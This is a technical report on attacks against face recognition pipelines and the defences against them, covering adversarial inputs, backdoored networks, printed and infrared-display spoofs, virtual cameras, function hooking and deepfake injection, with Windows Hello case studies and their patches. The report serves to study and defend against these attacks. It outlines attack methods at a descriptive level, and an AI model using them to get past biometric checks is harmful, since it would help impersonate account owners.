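# Attacks on face recognition pipelines and how trust between components affects them

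## How a face recognition pipeline works and where it can be attacked

Face recognition automatically compares faces in images to establish who a person is. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares the face at the camera with one stored record, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification, the person claims no identity, and the system searches a whole collection of records for a match. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists mobile payments, airport security and checks for duplicate identity cards among the current uses.

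The idea of face recognition dates from the 1960s and the first successful system from the early 1990s, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020). Accuracy rose sharply with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples during training. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace, a nine-layer network trained on four million face images, came close to human performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of photographs from the web. Later networks score above 99.8% on it. These scores come from photographs that nobody altered to fool the network, so they are a poor guide to how well a system resists such alterations.

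A working face recognition system is a pipeline, a chain of components that turns a camera image into an accept or reject decision. Each component works on the output of the one before it. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline with three separately trained networks. The walk-through below uses its image sizes, but other products use different sizes and sometimes a different order.

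### One login, from camera to decision

Suppose a bank customer registered her face last year and now logs in with it. At registration, or enrolment, the system ran her picture through most of the pipeline and stored the result. When she logs in, it runs a new picture through the same steps and compares the result with the stored one.

During capture, the camera records a frame or a few seconds of video. Later stages treat this input as a record of what is in front of the lens at that moment. They assume that a live person is there and that the input came from this camera.

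**Decoding and resizing.** Phones and cameras usually deliver compressed files. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and shrinks the grid to the size the next network accepts, here 640 × 640. Shrinking a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph to a width of 640 leaves one pixel for every 39 in the original. The assumption is that the small picture still shows what the large one showed.

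**Detection.** The detector takes the resized image and returns a box and a set of landmarks for each face it finds. Four numbers define the box, and ten give the coordinates of the five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The detector is trained to find patterns that look like faces, so even when it works correctly, it will put a box around a good printed portrait. Later components depend on the box containing a face, the landmarks being in the right places and, if there are several people in the frame, the software having picked the right one.

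**Alignment** rotates, scales and crops the face so that its landmarks fall on fixed positions, and returns an image of 112 × 112 pixels. The calculation is purely geometric, so if the landmarks are wrong by 30 degrees, the face comes out turned by 30 degrees and this step does not detect the error. The extractor later in the pipeline depends heavily on correct alignment. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment. This cut the error rate by about two thirds, from 1.13% to 0.37%.

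**Liveness check.** Presentation attack detection (PAD) is meant to distinguish a live face from a print, a screen or a mask. It takes a crop of the face and outputs a "live" score and a "fake" score, which the software converts into a pass or a fail. In the pipeline of Le Roux and colleagues, the PAD network takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, while the feature extractor takes the aligned face at 112 × 112. These are different images made from the same frame, so a pass is evidence about the face being identified only if both images show the same thing.

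**Feature extraction.** The extractor converts the aligned face from 37,632 numbers into 512, called an embedding. During training, a penalty pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart by a margin. This grouping carries over to people who were not in the training data, so a bank can enrol a new customer without retraining the extractor. However, the extractor returns an embedding for any image, even a picture of a wall, and that embedding looks like any other.

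**Comparison and decision.** The matcher computes how similar today's embedding is to the template, which is the stored embedding of the enrolled person. It applies a threshold and passes the outcome to the bank's application, which opens the account or refuses. The matcher relies on the assumption that similar embeddings come from the same person. The application relies on this assumption and all the earlier ones.

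### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their vector lengths. The score s ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The system accepts if s is at least the threshold and rejects otherwise.

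Suppose the matcher's threshold is 0.40. It accepts a customer whose new embedding scores 0.62 against her template, and rejects a stranger who claims her identity and scores 0.18. These scores are cosine similarities, not probabilities, and a score of 0.41 is accepted just as 0.99 is. A similarity of 0.62 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees, 0.40 to 66 degrees and 0.18 to 80 degrees. The stranger therefore only needs to turn his embedding about 13 degrees towards the customer's to be accepted, and doesn't have to reproduce hers.

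Some papers, including the one by Le Roux and colleagues, state the rule as a maximum distance. For embeddings of length 1 the two rules are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so a similarity threshold of 0.40 becomes a distance limit of about 1.10. Comparing thresholds across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

Two error rates describe the matcher at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so a single accuracy figure is of little use without the threshold at which it was measured.

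At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, a random stranger attempting a single login has about the same chance of success as someone guessing a four-digit PIN once. The risk is higher in identification, where the system compares one face against many templates. If it searches a stranger's face against 10,000 templates at the same threshold, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take an FMR of roughly one in a million, which requires a stricter threshold that also rejects more of the right people.

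The independence condition matters because all 10,000 comparisons use the same new image. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), a report from IBM Research, borrows animal names from speaker recognition to describe how error rates differ between people. Most people are "sheep", whom the system handles well. "Goats" cause most of the false rejections. "Lambs" are enrolled people whom others easily match, and "wolves" are people who easily match others. If some people are wolves, the average stranger's chance of a false match in the search is somewhat below 63%, and a wolf's chance is far above it.

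Testers measure the false match rate (FMR) by comparing people at random, but an attacker can look for a "lamb", a person who is easy to impersonate. In the same report, Bolle and colleagues expect much higher error rates when an attacker picks the right target, even if he doesn't alter the image.

### What attackers want and what they know

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered by optimisation so that a model gives a wrong output. Vakhshiteh and colleagues write the basic problem for a classifier, a network that assigns each image a label: find the image x′ closest to the original x for which the label changes. For the login above, with f as the extractor, t as the customer's template and τ as the threshold, the equivalent is:

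minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to s(f(x′), t) ≥ τ

The attacker starts from his own picture and looks for the smallest change that moves his embedding across the decision boundary. The literature emphasizes changes that people can't see, but at an unattended login a visible change can also work if the other components let it pass. The change can also be physical, such as a printed pattern that the attacker wears, but it then has to work despite the effects of the camera, lighting and head movement.

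The problem above describes impersonation, in which the attacker wants the system to accept him as somebody else. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, he wants the system not to match him to himself. Dodging is no use for logging in to a bank, but it defeats a watchlist. It is also easier than impersonation, according to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, because any wrong answer is enough. The attacker can turn his embedding away from his own template in many directions, whereas an impersonator has to turn his towards one particular template.

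Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. He may then train or obtain a substitute model, build the adversarial example against it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of such examples to work on models other than the one used to make them. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, in which the attacker trains an image generator with access to the target model, then produces new examples without that access.

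A prudent designer assumes that the attacker knows the extractor unless they have good reason not to. Le Roux and colleagues list pretrained weights among the things developers commonly take from outside, and if those weights are public, an attacker can download them too. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is realistic, because developers rarely publish their parameters. They are probably right about models built in-house, such as a bank's.

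### Trust between components

One component trusts another when it acts on the other's output without checking it independently. In the walk-through above, the aligner trusts the detector's landmarks and the matcher trusts the extractor's embedding. Some of this trust is unavoidable, since dividing the work among components would be pointless if each one repeated the previous one's work. Trust becomes a problem when a component relies on something that no earlier component has established. For example, a detector's box establishes that a region resembles a face. If the application treats the box as evidence that a person is present, it relies on a security claim that no component has checked.

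A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern in the image. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 pipeline configurations against 15 attack scenarios, each with a backdoor in one network. They found that one such network can be enough to compromise the whole system, and that the extractor is not always the best one to attack. A tampered detector or liveness check can also compromise the system, because the untouched components after it use its output as usual.

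### The eight points of attack

The standard map of where an attacker can enter is older than any of these networks. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, identified eight points in a general biometric system. Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, reproduces the scheme, which for faces comes to this:

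1. The sensor: somebody shows the camera a fake.
2. The link from the sensor to the feature extractor: somebody replays an old image or substitutes another.
3. The feature extractor: somebody replaces or subverts it so that it returns features of his choosing.
4. The link from the extractor to the matcher: somebody alters the embedding on the way.
5. The matcher: somebody makes it return a score of his choosing.
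6. The template database: somebody changes or adds a template.
7. The link from the database to the matcher: somebody alters the template on the way.
8. The link from the matcher to the application: somebody overrides the decision.

Busch (2017), in *Biometric Systems and PAD*, credits the scheme with inspiring the overview of attacks in ISO/IEC 30107-1, part of the international standard on presentation attacks. Later authors have extended it. A year after the original, Bolle and colleagues, including all three original authors, listed eleven points, among them enrolment and the protected application. They renumbered the points from the sixth onward, so "point 6" in one document can be "point 10" in another. This report uses the 2001 numbering. Roberts describes a framework with 20 attack points and complains, with some justification, that the models had become too complex for practitioners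 to use.

Four of the eight points (2, 4, 7 and 8) are links. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) classes attacks on them as replay attacks and notes that password and token systems face similar ones. According to *Security in biometric systems* (2020), a link is very hard to attack when the components at both ends sit in one device. Point 2 is therefore well protected in a door terminal that houses everything in one sealed box. In a bank's remote login, however, the customer's phone takes the picture and a distant server analyses it, so the link at point 2 runs through a device that the attacker may own.

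Encryption and digital signatures help protect the links between components, but Roberts notes that they don't help at point 1, because the attacker presents the fake to the camera before there is any data to protect.

The table shows where each main class of attack enters the pipeline and where it takes effect, since these are often different points.

| Attack class | Enters at | Takes effect in | Assumption of the next component that fails |
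|---|---|---|---|
| Presented fakes (print, screen, mask) | 1 | The camera's output | The frame shows a live person |
| Injected images | 2 | The input to decoding and detection | The frame came from the genuine camera in this session |
| Inputs aimed at preprocessing or detection | 1 or 2 | Resizing, detection or alignment, all inside 3 | The crop shows what the original image showed, and holds one correctly placed face |
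| Inputs aimed at the matcher | 1 or 2 | The embedding that 3 returns, and so the score at 5 | Similar embeddings come from the same person |
| Tampered models | 3 or 5 | Whichever model the attacker altered | The output comes from the model that the developer meant to deploy |
| Tampered templates | 6 or 7, or 1 during enrolment or updating | The comparison at 5 | The template belongs to the person whose name it carries |

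Filling in the table shows that the 2001 map is too coarse for current face pipelines. It draws the feature extractor as one box, but that box now contains decoding, resizing, detection, alignment, the liveness check and the extractor itself. The map doesn't number the handovers between these components as attack points, so a team that carefully checks all eight points can still overlook what happens between its detector and its aligner.

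The division between direct and indirect attacks has also blurred. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (Galbally, 2022) makes the usual distinction. Direct attacks target the sensor and need no knowledge of the system, while indirect attacks need some knowledge of its inner workings and, in most cases, physical access to its components. A printed photograph fits this definition of a direct attack, but a wearable adversarial pattern does not, because the attacker shows it to the camera but computes it using a recognition model, either the target or a substitute.

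The classical attack at points 3 and 5 is a Trojan horse, a malicious program that bypasses the extractor or the matcher. A backdoored network achieves the same effect through its weights, leaving the program code unchanged, so inspecting the software will not reveal the backdoor.

Finally, attackers can alter templates without access to the database. Some systems automatically update a template with new images of its owner to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic exploit this procedure by submitting a series of intermediate samples that gradually shift the template from the victim towards the attacker. The attacker has no digital access to the sensor and does not know the victim's template or the matcher's decision boundary. The attack enters at point 1 and corrupts the template at point 6 through updates that the system's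 own rules allow.

### CWE-1039: a software category for the weakness

Since 2018, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has included an entry for part of this problem. The CWE is a public catalogue of software flaw types, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, that developers use to classify individual vulnerabilities. The entry, *CWE-1039*, covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs such as images or sound, but fail to detect or properly handle inputs that somebody has modified or constructed to cause a wrong recognition. Since April 2025 its title has been "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism".

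MITRE's wording places the flaw in the product. Every recognition model makes mistakes, and MITRE treats a mistake as a vulnerability when a security decision depends on it. The first consequence it lists is that an attacker can bypass a protection mechanism and gain excess privileges. One way the weakness can arise is that a developer does not apply external validation to the algorithm's inputs, which this report calls misplaced trust. Microsoft has used the category for face recognition, filing a *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) under it.

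The MITRE entry is a coarse tool for finding the fault. MITRE classes it as very abstract and has no more specific entries under it, so an attack that fools the detector gets the same number as one that fools the matcher. MITRE also asks analysts to look for the root cause before they use the entry. Several of the suggested remedies change the model itself, for example adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Kilany and Mahfouz caution that models hardened this way remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The entry also suggests changes to the pipeline around the model: comparing the results of several models, handing uncertain cases to a person or a fallback system, and returning less detailed scores so that an attacker learns less from each attempt.

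## Checking the capture: fake faces at the camera and injected images

The login described earlier depends on a live person being in front of the lens and on the frames that reach the bank coming from the customer's camera during that login. The liveness check (PAD) tests whether the person is live. Injection attack detection (IAD) looks for signs that somebody has replaced the camera's output with other images before the system analyses it.

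### Why passing one check says nothing about the other

Suppose an attacker holds a printed portrait of the customer up to a genuine phone. The phone's own camera takes the picture at that moment, so there is no injection for IAD to detect, and only PAD can stop the login. Now suppose he feeds the bank's app a video of the customer, recorded on her own webcam, in place of the phone's camera feed. Even a perfect liveness check would pass the video, because it shows a live person with real skin and blinking eyes, although she was recorded earlier on a different camera.

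A better PAD network therefore doesn't solve the injection problem. Many PAD networks learn to spot traces of paper, glass or screen pixels, which appear when a camera photographs a copy. An injected file goes straight into the software, so it need not contain these traces. Some injected files are deepfakes, videos in which software has generated or replaced a face. These may contain visible flaws, so an image check that looks for such flaws will stop some injections, but it would miss an injected recording of the real customer.

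*Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the two checks disagreed. A deepfake made from a source photograph and a public video passed the paper's own liveness check, which looked for blinking and eye movement. It failed a test of photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), a faint, fixed noise pattern that can identify a camera because the pixels of its sensor respond slightly differently to light. The experiment used three cameras and a very simple liveness check, so it gives no useful error rates. The PRNU test also has the opposite weakness. It would pass a printed photo held up to the customer's own phone, because the resulting image would carry the right noise pattern.

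The word "liveness" adds to the confusion because it can cover both presentation attack detection (PAD) and injection attack detection (IAD). Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, used it for both at an October 2026 conference of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. She also stressed that the two often need separate treatment, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). A buyer whose supplier promises "liveness detection" should therefore ask which of the two it means and request test results for each, since they have separate test standards.

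### What liveness checks look at

PAD methods look for something that live faces have and fakes lack. Each method also assumes something about what an attacker can make.

| Cue | What the check measures | What it assumes about fakes | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Fine detail of skin, print dots, screen pixels, blur | Copying a face leaves visible traces | Better copies, or cameras and lighting that the network has not seen |
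| Movement | Blinking, head motion, slight colour changes with the pulse | A fake keeps still or moves like a flat sheet | Replayed video |
| Depth | The shape of the face | A fake is flat | A three-dimensional mask |
| Near-infrared response | How the face looks under infrared light | Screens show nothing in infrared, and other materials look unlike skin | A display that works in infrared |
| Response to changing light | Reflections from the skin or eyes when the device lights up | A fake can't show light that the system chose a moment ago | Software that adds the right reflection quickly enough |

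Texture is the oldest of these cues and needs no extra hardware. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) describes how early researchers designed measures of texture, image quality and motion by hand, and how later ones trained neural networks. A network trained only on the labels "live" and "fake" often picks up superficial cues, such as the edge of a screen in the picture. To prevent this, researchers also train the network to predict more detailed information, such as the depth at every pixel, which should have the shape of a face for a live person and be flat for a print. These networks perform well within one dataset but often do worse on data from a different source. A laboratory score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to performance for a bank whose customers use hundreds of phone models.

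Depth estimated from a colour picture is much weaker evidence than measured depth, because the estimate rests on shading and perspective, which a good photograph reproduces. A structured-light sensor, such as the one in Apple's Face ID, projects a pattern and calculates the shape of the face from the way the pattern bends. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to come back, and a pair of cameras can compare two views. A screen is flat to all of these sensors, whatever it shows. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that more advanced fakes can still get past depth sensors. Masks are the obvious candidates because they have the right shape, although Hu and colleagues note that researchers usually consider them less critical, since the material differs from skin in texture. Depth and texture checks can therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

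In some checks, the device changes the light on the face. The method in *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices* (2019) compares one picture taken with a flash and one taken without. The curved, glassy surface of a live eye shows a white spot only in the flash picture. A print or a screen gives the same result in both pictures, with no spot in either, or a spot in both if the attacker copied a portrait taken with a flash.

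*Aurora Guard* (2021) extends this to the whole face with a random sequence of colours and brightness levels on the phone's screen. It relies on the Lambertian model, which treats skin as a matt surface. In that model the brightness of a point is

I = ρ(a + k n·l)

where ρ is the share of light that the skin reflects, a is the room light, k is the strength of the screen's light, n is the direction in which the skin faces and l is the direction of the screen. If the screen changes from k₁ to k₂ between two frames, and the face hardly moves, subtracting one frame from the other gives

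I₂ − I₁ = ρ(k₂ − k₁) n·l

The room light cancels out, leaving a signal that depends on the surface normal n, and so on the shape of the face. n varies across the nose and cheeks of a live face but is the same everywhere on a flat print. The network uses such differences to judge liveness and to estimate the light sequence. The estimated sequence can help detect injected video, because a video recorded last month can't contain a light sequence that the system picked today.

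### Red Bleed: a display that works in near-infrared

Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, recognises faces in near-infrared light at 850 nanometres, just beyond what people can see. A small infrared lamp lights the face, so the camera works in the dark. Using infrared also seemed to rule out replayed video, because ordinary screens emit visible light and look black to an infrared camera. A replay would require a screen that shows infrared pictures, and no company had a reason to sell one because its customers would see nothing on it.

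Hu and colleagues built such a display by modifying an ordinary liquid crystal panel for less than 400 US dollars. They enrolled 22 volunteers from seven countries, aged from their 20s to their 60s, on a Windows 11 laptop with default settings. They tested camera modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo, making 20 attempts per volunteer on each. All 1,320 attempts succeeded with infrared video they had captured of the volunteers.

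The 1,320 attempts are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because attempts on the same person resemble each other. Success with all 22 people is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 13% of people being resistant, which would still leave most people vulnerable. Testing three brands also adds less evidence than three independent tests would, because the modules only supplied the images and Windows made the decision each time. The result is strong evidence of a flaw in how Windows used infrared images, and the authors warn that iris and palm recognition systems built on the same assumption may share it.

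A single still photograph on the same display did not unlock the laptop. The researchers believe Microsoft had added a check for change over time after earlier attacks. Video passes such a check because it contains natural movement.

Secretly filming somebody in good infrared light is difficult, so the researchers also tried generating the video from ordinary colour footage. To turn visible-light faces into infrared ones, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it. They tested the output only on the HP module. When the training data included nine pairs of infrared and colour images of the target, the attack succeeded in 97.73% of attempts. The paper's introduction gives 97.93%, but 97.73% matches 430 successes in 440 attempts. All ten failures described in the paper came from one white American volunteer, and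 the researchers suspect this is because nearly all the faces in the training data were Asian.

With a single pair of images, the success rate was 61.25%. That would be 269.5 successes in 440 attempts, so the authors probably tested fewer volunteers. The method did not work well enough without any images of the target in the training data. The attack in this experiment therefore needed at least one infrared picture of the victim, which an attacker with only social media photographs would not have. The authors expect that more training data would remove this requirement.

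The attack failed completely when Windows used both of its cameras. A setting called enhanced anti-spoofing turns on the colour camera as well as the infrared one, and the infrared display gives the colour camera no usable face. The setting has costs:

- Signing in takes longer.
- It works less well in dim light, because the colour camera needs a good picture. Windows also becomes stricter after each failed attempt, so an owner who fails once in a dark room finds the next attempt harder.
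- The user has to open the privacy shutter over the colour camera, which could stay closed with infrared alone.

These drawbacks help explain why the setting was off by default. According to the policy text in Tenable's *Configure enhanced anti-spoofing*, Windows doesn't require it unless an administrator configures it to, and requiring it disables face sign-in on devices that don't support it.

Hu and colleagues reported the attack in September 2024, and Microsoft (2025) released a patch on 8 April 2025 that requires the colour camera to see a visible face before Windows Hello will sign a user in. Microsoft tells users who can no longer sign in when the light is low or the lens is covered that this is a "design change for enhanced security". In effect, some of the drawbacks of the stronger setting now apply to everybody. Microsoft doesn't explain in the patch notes whether Windows also compares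 the colour face with the infrared one. This matters to anyone copying the design, because a colour check that accepts any face shows that somebody is there, but not that the infrared picture is of the same person.

Even after the patch, the May 2026 version of STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows 11 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a checklist for securing US military computers, counts it as a fault if the stronger setting is off. The setting has not always been enough, though. In 2017, testers at the German firm SySS used a specially printed infrared photograph to get into two older versions of Windows 10 with the setting on. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that stopping the attack required a newer version of Windows 10, the setting turned on, and enrolling the user's face again.

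The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-26644, and Microsoft rates its severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10. The score is low partly because an attacker must be at the device. Microsoft also assumed no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that signs a stranger in to somebody else's account. The score would be 6.7 if Microsoft had assumed a high loss of confidentiality, as it did for the injection flaw described next.

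### CyberArk's finding: any USB device could be the camera

Red Bleed used a false face in front of a genuine camera. Four years earlier, researchers at the security company CyberArk had attacked Windows Hello with a false camera. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes the attack, which Tsarfati reported to Microsoft in March 2021. His team programmed a USB device to behave like an external camera compatible with Windows Hello, plugged it into a laptop and had it transmit stored pictures of the laptop's owner. Windows accepted the pictures and signed the attacker in.

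Tsarfati says the flaw arose because Windows Hello accepted an external source of data as a root of trust, the part of a system on which all its other security decisions depend. A USB device identifies itself to the computer when it is plugged in, and the USB specification gives the computer no way to verify that identity. Keyboards have the same weakness, but a fake keyboard is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know the password, while a fake camera needs only a picture of the user's face, which is regularly visible in public.

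Windows also ignored the colour frames that a compatible camera sends with its infrared frames. When the researchers sent genuine infrared frames of their target with colour frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob, the login succeeded. One infrared picture of the target was enough, as long as the stream contained some change from frame to frame. Tsarfati suspects, but did not test, that the liveness check of the time looked for such changes, which the attacker fully controlled.

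According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attack worked only if the owner used face sign-in and the attacker had physical possession of the device, infrared images of the owner and a custom camera. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) rates the flaw "Important", with a score of 5.7, and reports no known use by criminals.

Microsoft's patch of 13 July 2021 restricts face sign-in to trusted cameras. Windows automatically trusts the camera a new user enrols with, and existing users had to enter their PIN once after the update. Anyone who wants more protection can block external cameras for face sign-in. Microsoft also pointed to Enhanced Sign-in Security, which protects against the attack but needs special hardware, drivers and firmware from the manufacturer.

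CyberArk's researchers replied that "implicit trust of input from peripheral devices remains" and that the computer should verify the integrity of a biometric device before trusting it. In August, after Microsoft had given them more details of its list of trusted devices, they still considered an attack possible if somebody duplicated an external camera already on the list, though they did not present a new demonstration. Their assessment is plausible because a list of trusted names gives little protection if a device can report any name. Accepting only the computer's built-in camera avoids the problem, as would an authenticated link between the sensor and the computer.

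The two Windows Hello attacks require largely different fixes. Authenticating the camera would not have stopped Red Bleed, because a genuine camera accurately transmitted what the display showed. Requiring a visible face in the colour picture does not prove where that picture came from, since a device that can inject infrared frames can also inject colour frames.

### Where and how attackers inject images

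At the FIDO conference, Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, named three points where an attacker can inject images into a remote login, according to Biometric Update. All three are in or around point 2 of the 2001 scheme, the link from the sensor to the feature extractor.

1. **The camera feed.** The app asks the operating system for the camera and receives another source.
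2. **Inside the app or the device.** The genuine camera works, but somebody exchanges its pictures after the app or the operating system has received them.
3. **Between the app and the remote service.** The app sends genuine pictures, and others arrive at the service that makes the decision.

Allgrove divides the methods into six groups. Four of them involve a false or modified capture device:

- Software virtual cameras are programs that present themselves to other programs as cameras and play whatever the user chooses.
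- Hardware virtual cameras are physical devices that pass themselves off as cameras, like the one CyberArk built.
- External video capture cards, which people normally use to bring a video signal into a computer, deliver prepared video as if it were live.
- Mobile device emulators imitate a whole phone on a computer, including its camera.

The other two methods replace the data from a genuine camera, so checks that examine the camera can miss them. In function hooking, the attacker changes a running program so that a request for the next camera frame returns one he supplies. In a man-in-the-middle attack, he intercepts the data between the app and the server and replaces it.

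The methods differ a lot in how well they work. Emulators "mostly don't work" against IAD systems, in Allgrove's words. He also said that vendors disagree about how much of the route they are responsible for. Some consider the data beyond their scope once their app has processed it. A bank that buys the capture app from one such vendor and the matching service from another may find that neither vendor checks the link between the two products.

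Injection attacks seem to be growing fast, but the public figures come from companies that sell protection against them. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* (2026) reports that iProov, a face verification vendor, saw injection attacks rise 741% in a year, and those on Apple's iOS rise 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. iProov counts attacks in its own traffic, so new customers and better detection would also raise the numbers. The iOS growth also starts from a low base, because attackers had mostly left those devices alone. The figures are reasonable evidence that a login from an iPhone no longer guarantees a genuine camera, but they don't show what share of logins are attacks.

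### Checking how the camera behaves

The simplest way to detect an injection attack would be to read the camera's name and reject known virtual cameras. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, found this nearly useless. The name did not identify the virtual camera software in 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions they collected (about three quarters), often because somebody had replaced it with a harmless label such as "front" or "back".

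They tested the camera's behaviour instead. Their web application sends the camera several requests to change its picture size and frame rate, including to unusual values. It records the requested settings, the settings the browser reports, the settings actually delivered and how long each change takes. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, which usually takes time, while a virtual camera makes the change in software and sometimes reports a change it has not made. In one pair of sessions on the same type of system, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of six requests, but nearly the same time for the other two. Because no single test is reliable, they trained a model on all the measurements together.

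The results come from more than 30,000 sessions and show a steep trade-off:

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The researchers, who work for the identity verification company Verigram, consider the first setting suitable where moderate security is enough, but it rejects one genuine user in seven. If 100 of 10,000 logins are attacks through virtual cameras, the check catches 90 of them and also rejects about 1,445 genuine users, so only one in 17 rejected logins is an attack. This is unacceptable as the sole basis for rejecting people, but the result could reasonably trigger a further check, and the researchers recommend using it as one layer among several. They report that a larger training set improved the results noticeably.

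Performance against new attackers may also be worse than the table suggests. Windows computers account for 42% of the attack sessions in the data but only about 7% of the genuine ones, so the model could score well partly by recognising the type of device. The study covers only virtual cameras used in browser logins. It excludes attacks that overwrite the video feed or hijack the session, which need other protection. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses, though they think the effort would probably exceed the benefit. That judgement was about attackers in 2025 and becomes less reliable as more services adopt the check.

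### Challenges and reflected patterns

A challenge is a request that the attacker can't know in advance, such as to turn the head left and then blink. An old recording will show the wrong movement. Software that swaps faces in real time weakens this defence, because the attacker can perform the movement himself while the software puts the customer's face over his. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes attackers who do this with one public photograph and a consumer graphics card. The paper tested passive deepfake detection combined with random gestures in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks, and found that certain gestures bring little or no benefit. It notes that designers often choose gestures by intuition. It also tested how long users take to complete a gesture as an additional signal.

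Not every face swap is good enough to be a threat. In Schuckers's laboratory, one app produced video in which every frame matched the target person. Another app's video looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements, and none of its frames matched. She also found that most fakes in the public datasets used to train detectors don't match the person they imitate. Detection rates on those datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how well detectors catch the fakes that matter here, which also have to fool the matcher.

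Reflected patterns are harder to fake. The screen shows a random series of shapes, and software checks that their reflections appear in the user's eyes in the same order. Schuckers presented this as an IAD method at the FIDO conference and said that it "really raises the bar", since an attacker using a deepfake would have to generate the correct reflection in real time without knowing which shape comes next.

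Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, worked out how large such a reflection is. The number of pixels it covers is roughly

N = (h r f M / (w d (d − f)))²

where h is the height of the pattern on the screen, r the radius of the eyeball, f the focal length of the camera, M the number of pixels in a vertical line of the sensor, w the height of the sensor and d the distance from the screen to the eye. For a laptop with a 720-line camera and a user 30 centimetres away, they arrive at about 256 pixels, a square of 16 by 16. That is enough for a triangle or a diamond. But the distance appears almost as a square inside the brackets, and the whole expression is squared again, so doubling the distance leaves only about a sixteenth of the pixels. At 60 centimetres, a more usual distance for a laptop, the same formula gives a square of about 4 by 4. A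 camera with three times as many lines would bring this back to about 12 by 12.

Guo and colleagues filmed two people over an ordinary video call at the favourable distance of about 30 centimetres, and made deepfakes of them with two real-time programs. The patterns showed clearly in the real eyes, but the deepfakes had almost no correlation with them. Room lighting made little difference. Colours were hard to recover, probably because of video compression, so the method relies on simple shapes with strong contrast. A test on two people is too small to show how often the method would reject genuine users, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution or anything covering the eyes can spoil the result. An attacker could also add a fixed pattern to his video in advance, so they recommend random and more complex patterns, but more complex patterns need more pixels, which are scarce.

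Random challenges only help if an attacker can't produce a matching response in time. *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and Zhang, 2018) flashes random pictures on the screen and checks both the light reflected from the face and its timing, because a real face reflects light immediately, while an attacker's software needs time to compute a response. The prototype reached an accuracy of 98.8%, in tests that predate current real-time deepfakes. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) combines two eye responses: where the person looks and how the pupil narrows in bright light. In Kably's simulations, several rounds of challenges improve the detection of deepfakes only if generating them causes some delay, and he has not yet tested the method on people.

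Face swapping adds less delay as graphics hardware and face-swapping software get faster. In a remote login, the server's timing measurement also includes network delay, which varies from one customer to the next. Measuring on the phone avoids the network delay, but then the server has to trust a measurement from a device that the attacker may own.

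## Checking detection: non-faces, printed faces and multiple faces

Whatever the camera delivers, the detector decides which part of the picture the later components treat as the customer's face. Even the liveness check in the bank example sees only a crop around a box that the detector returned. Detection can go wrong in three ways:

- The detector finds a face where there is none, and an object or a pattern goes on to the extractor.
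- The detector finds several faces, and the software continues with the wrong one.
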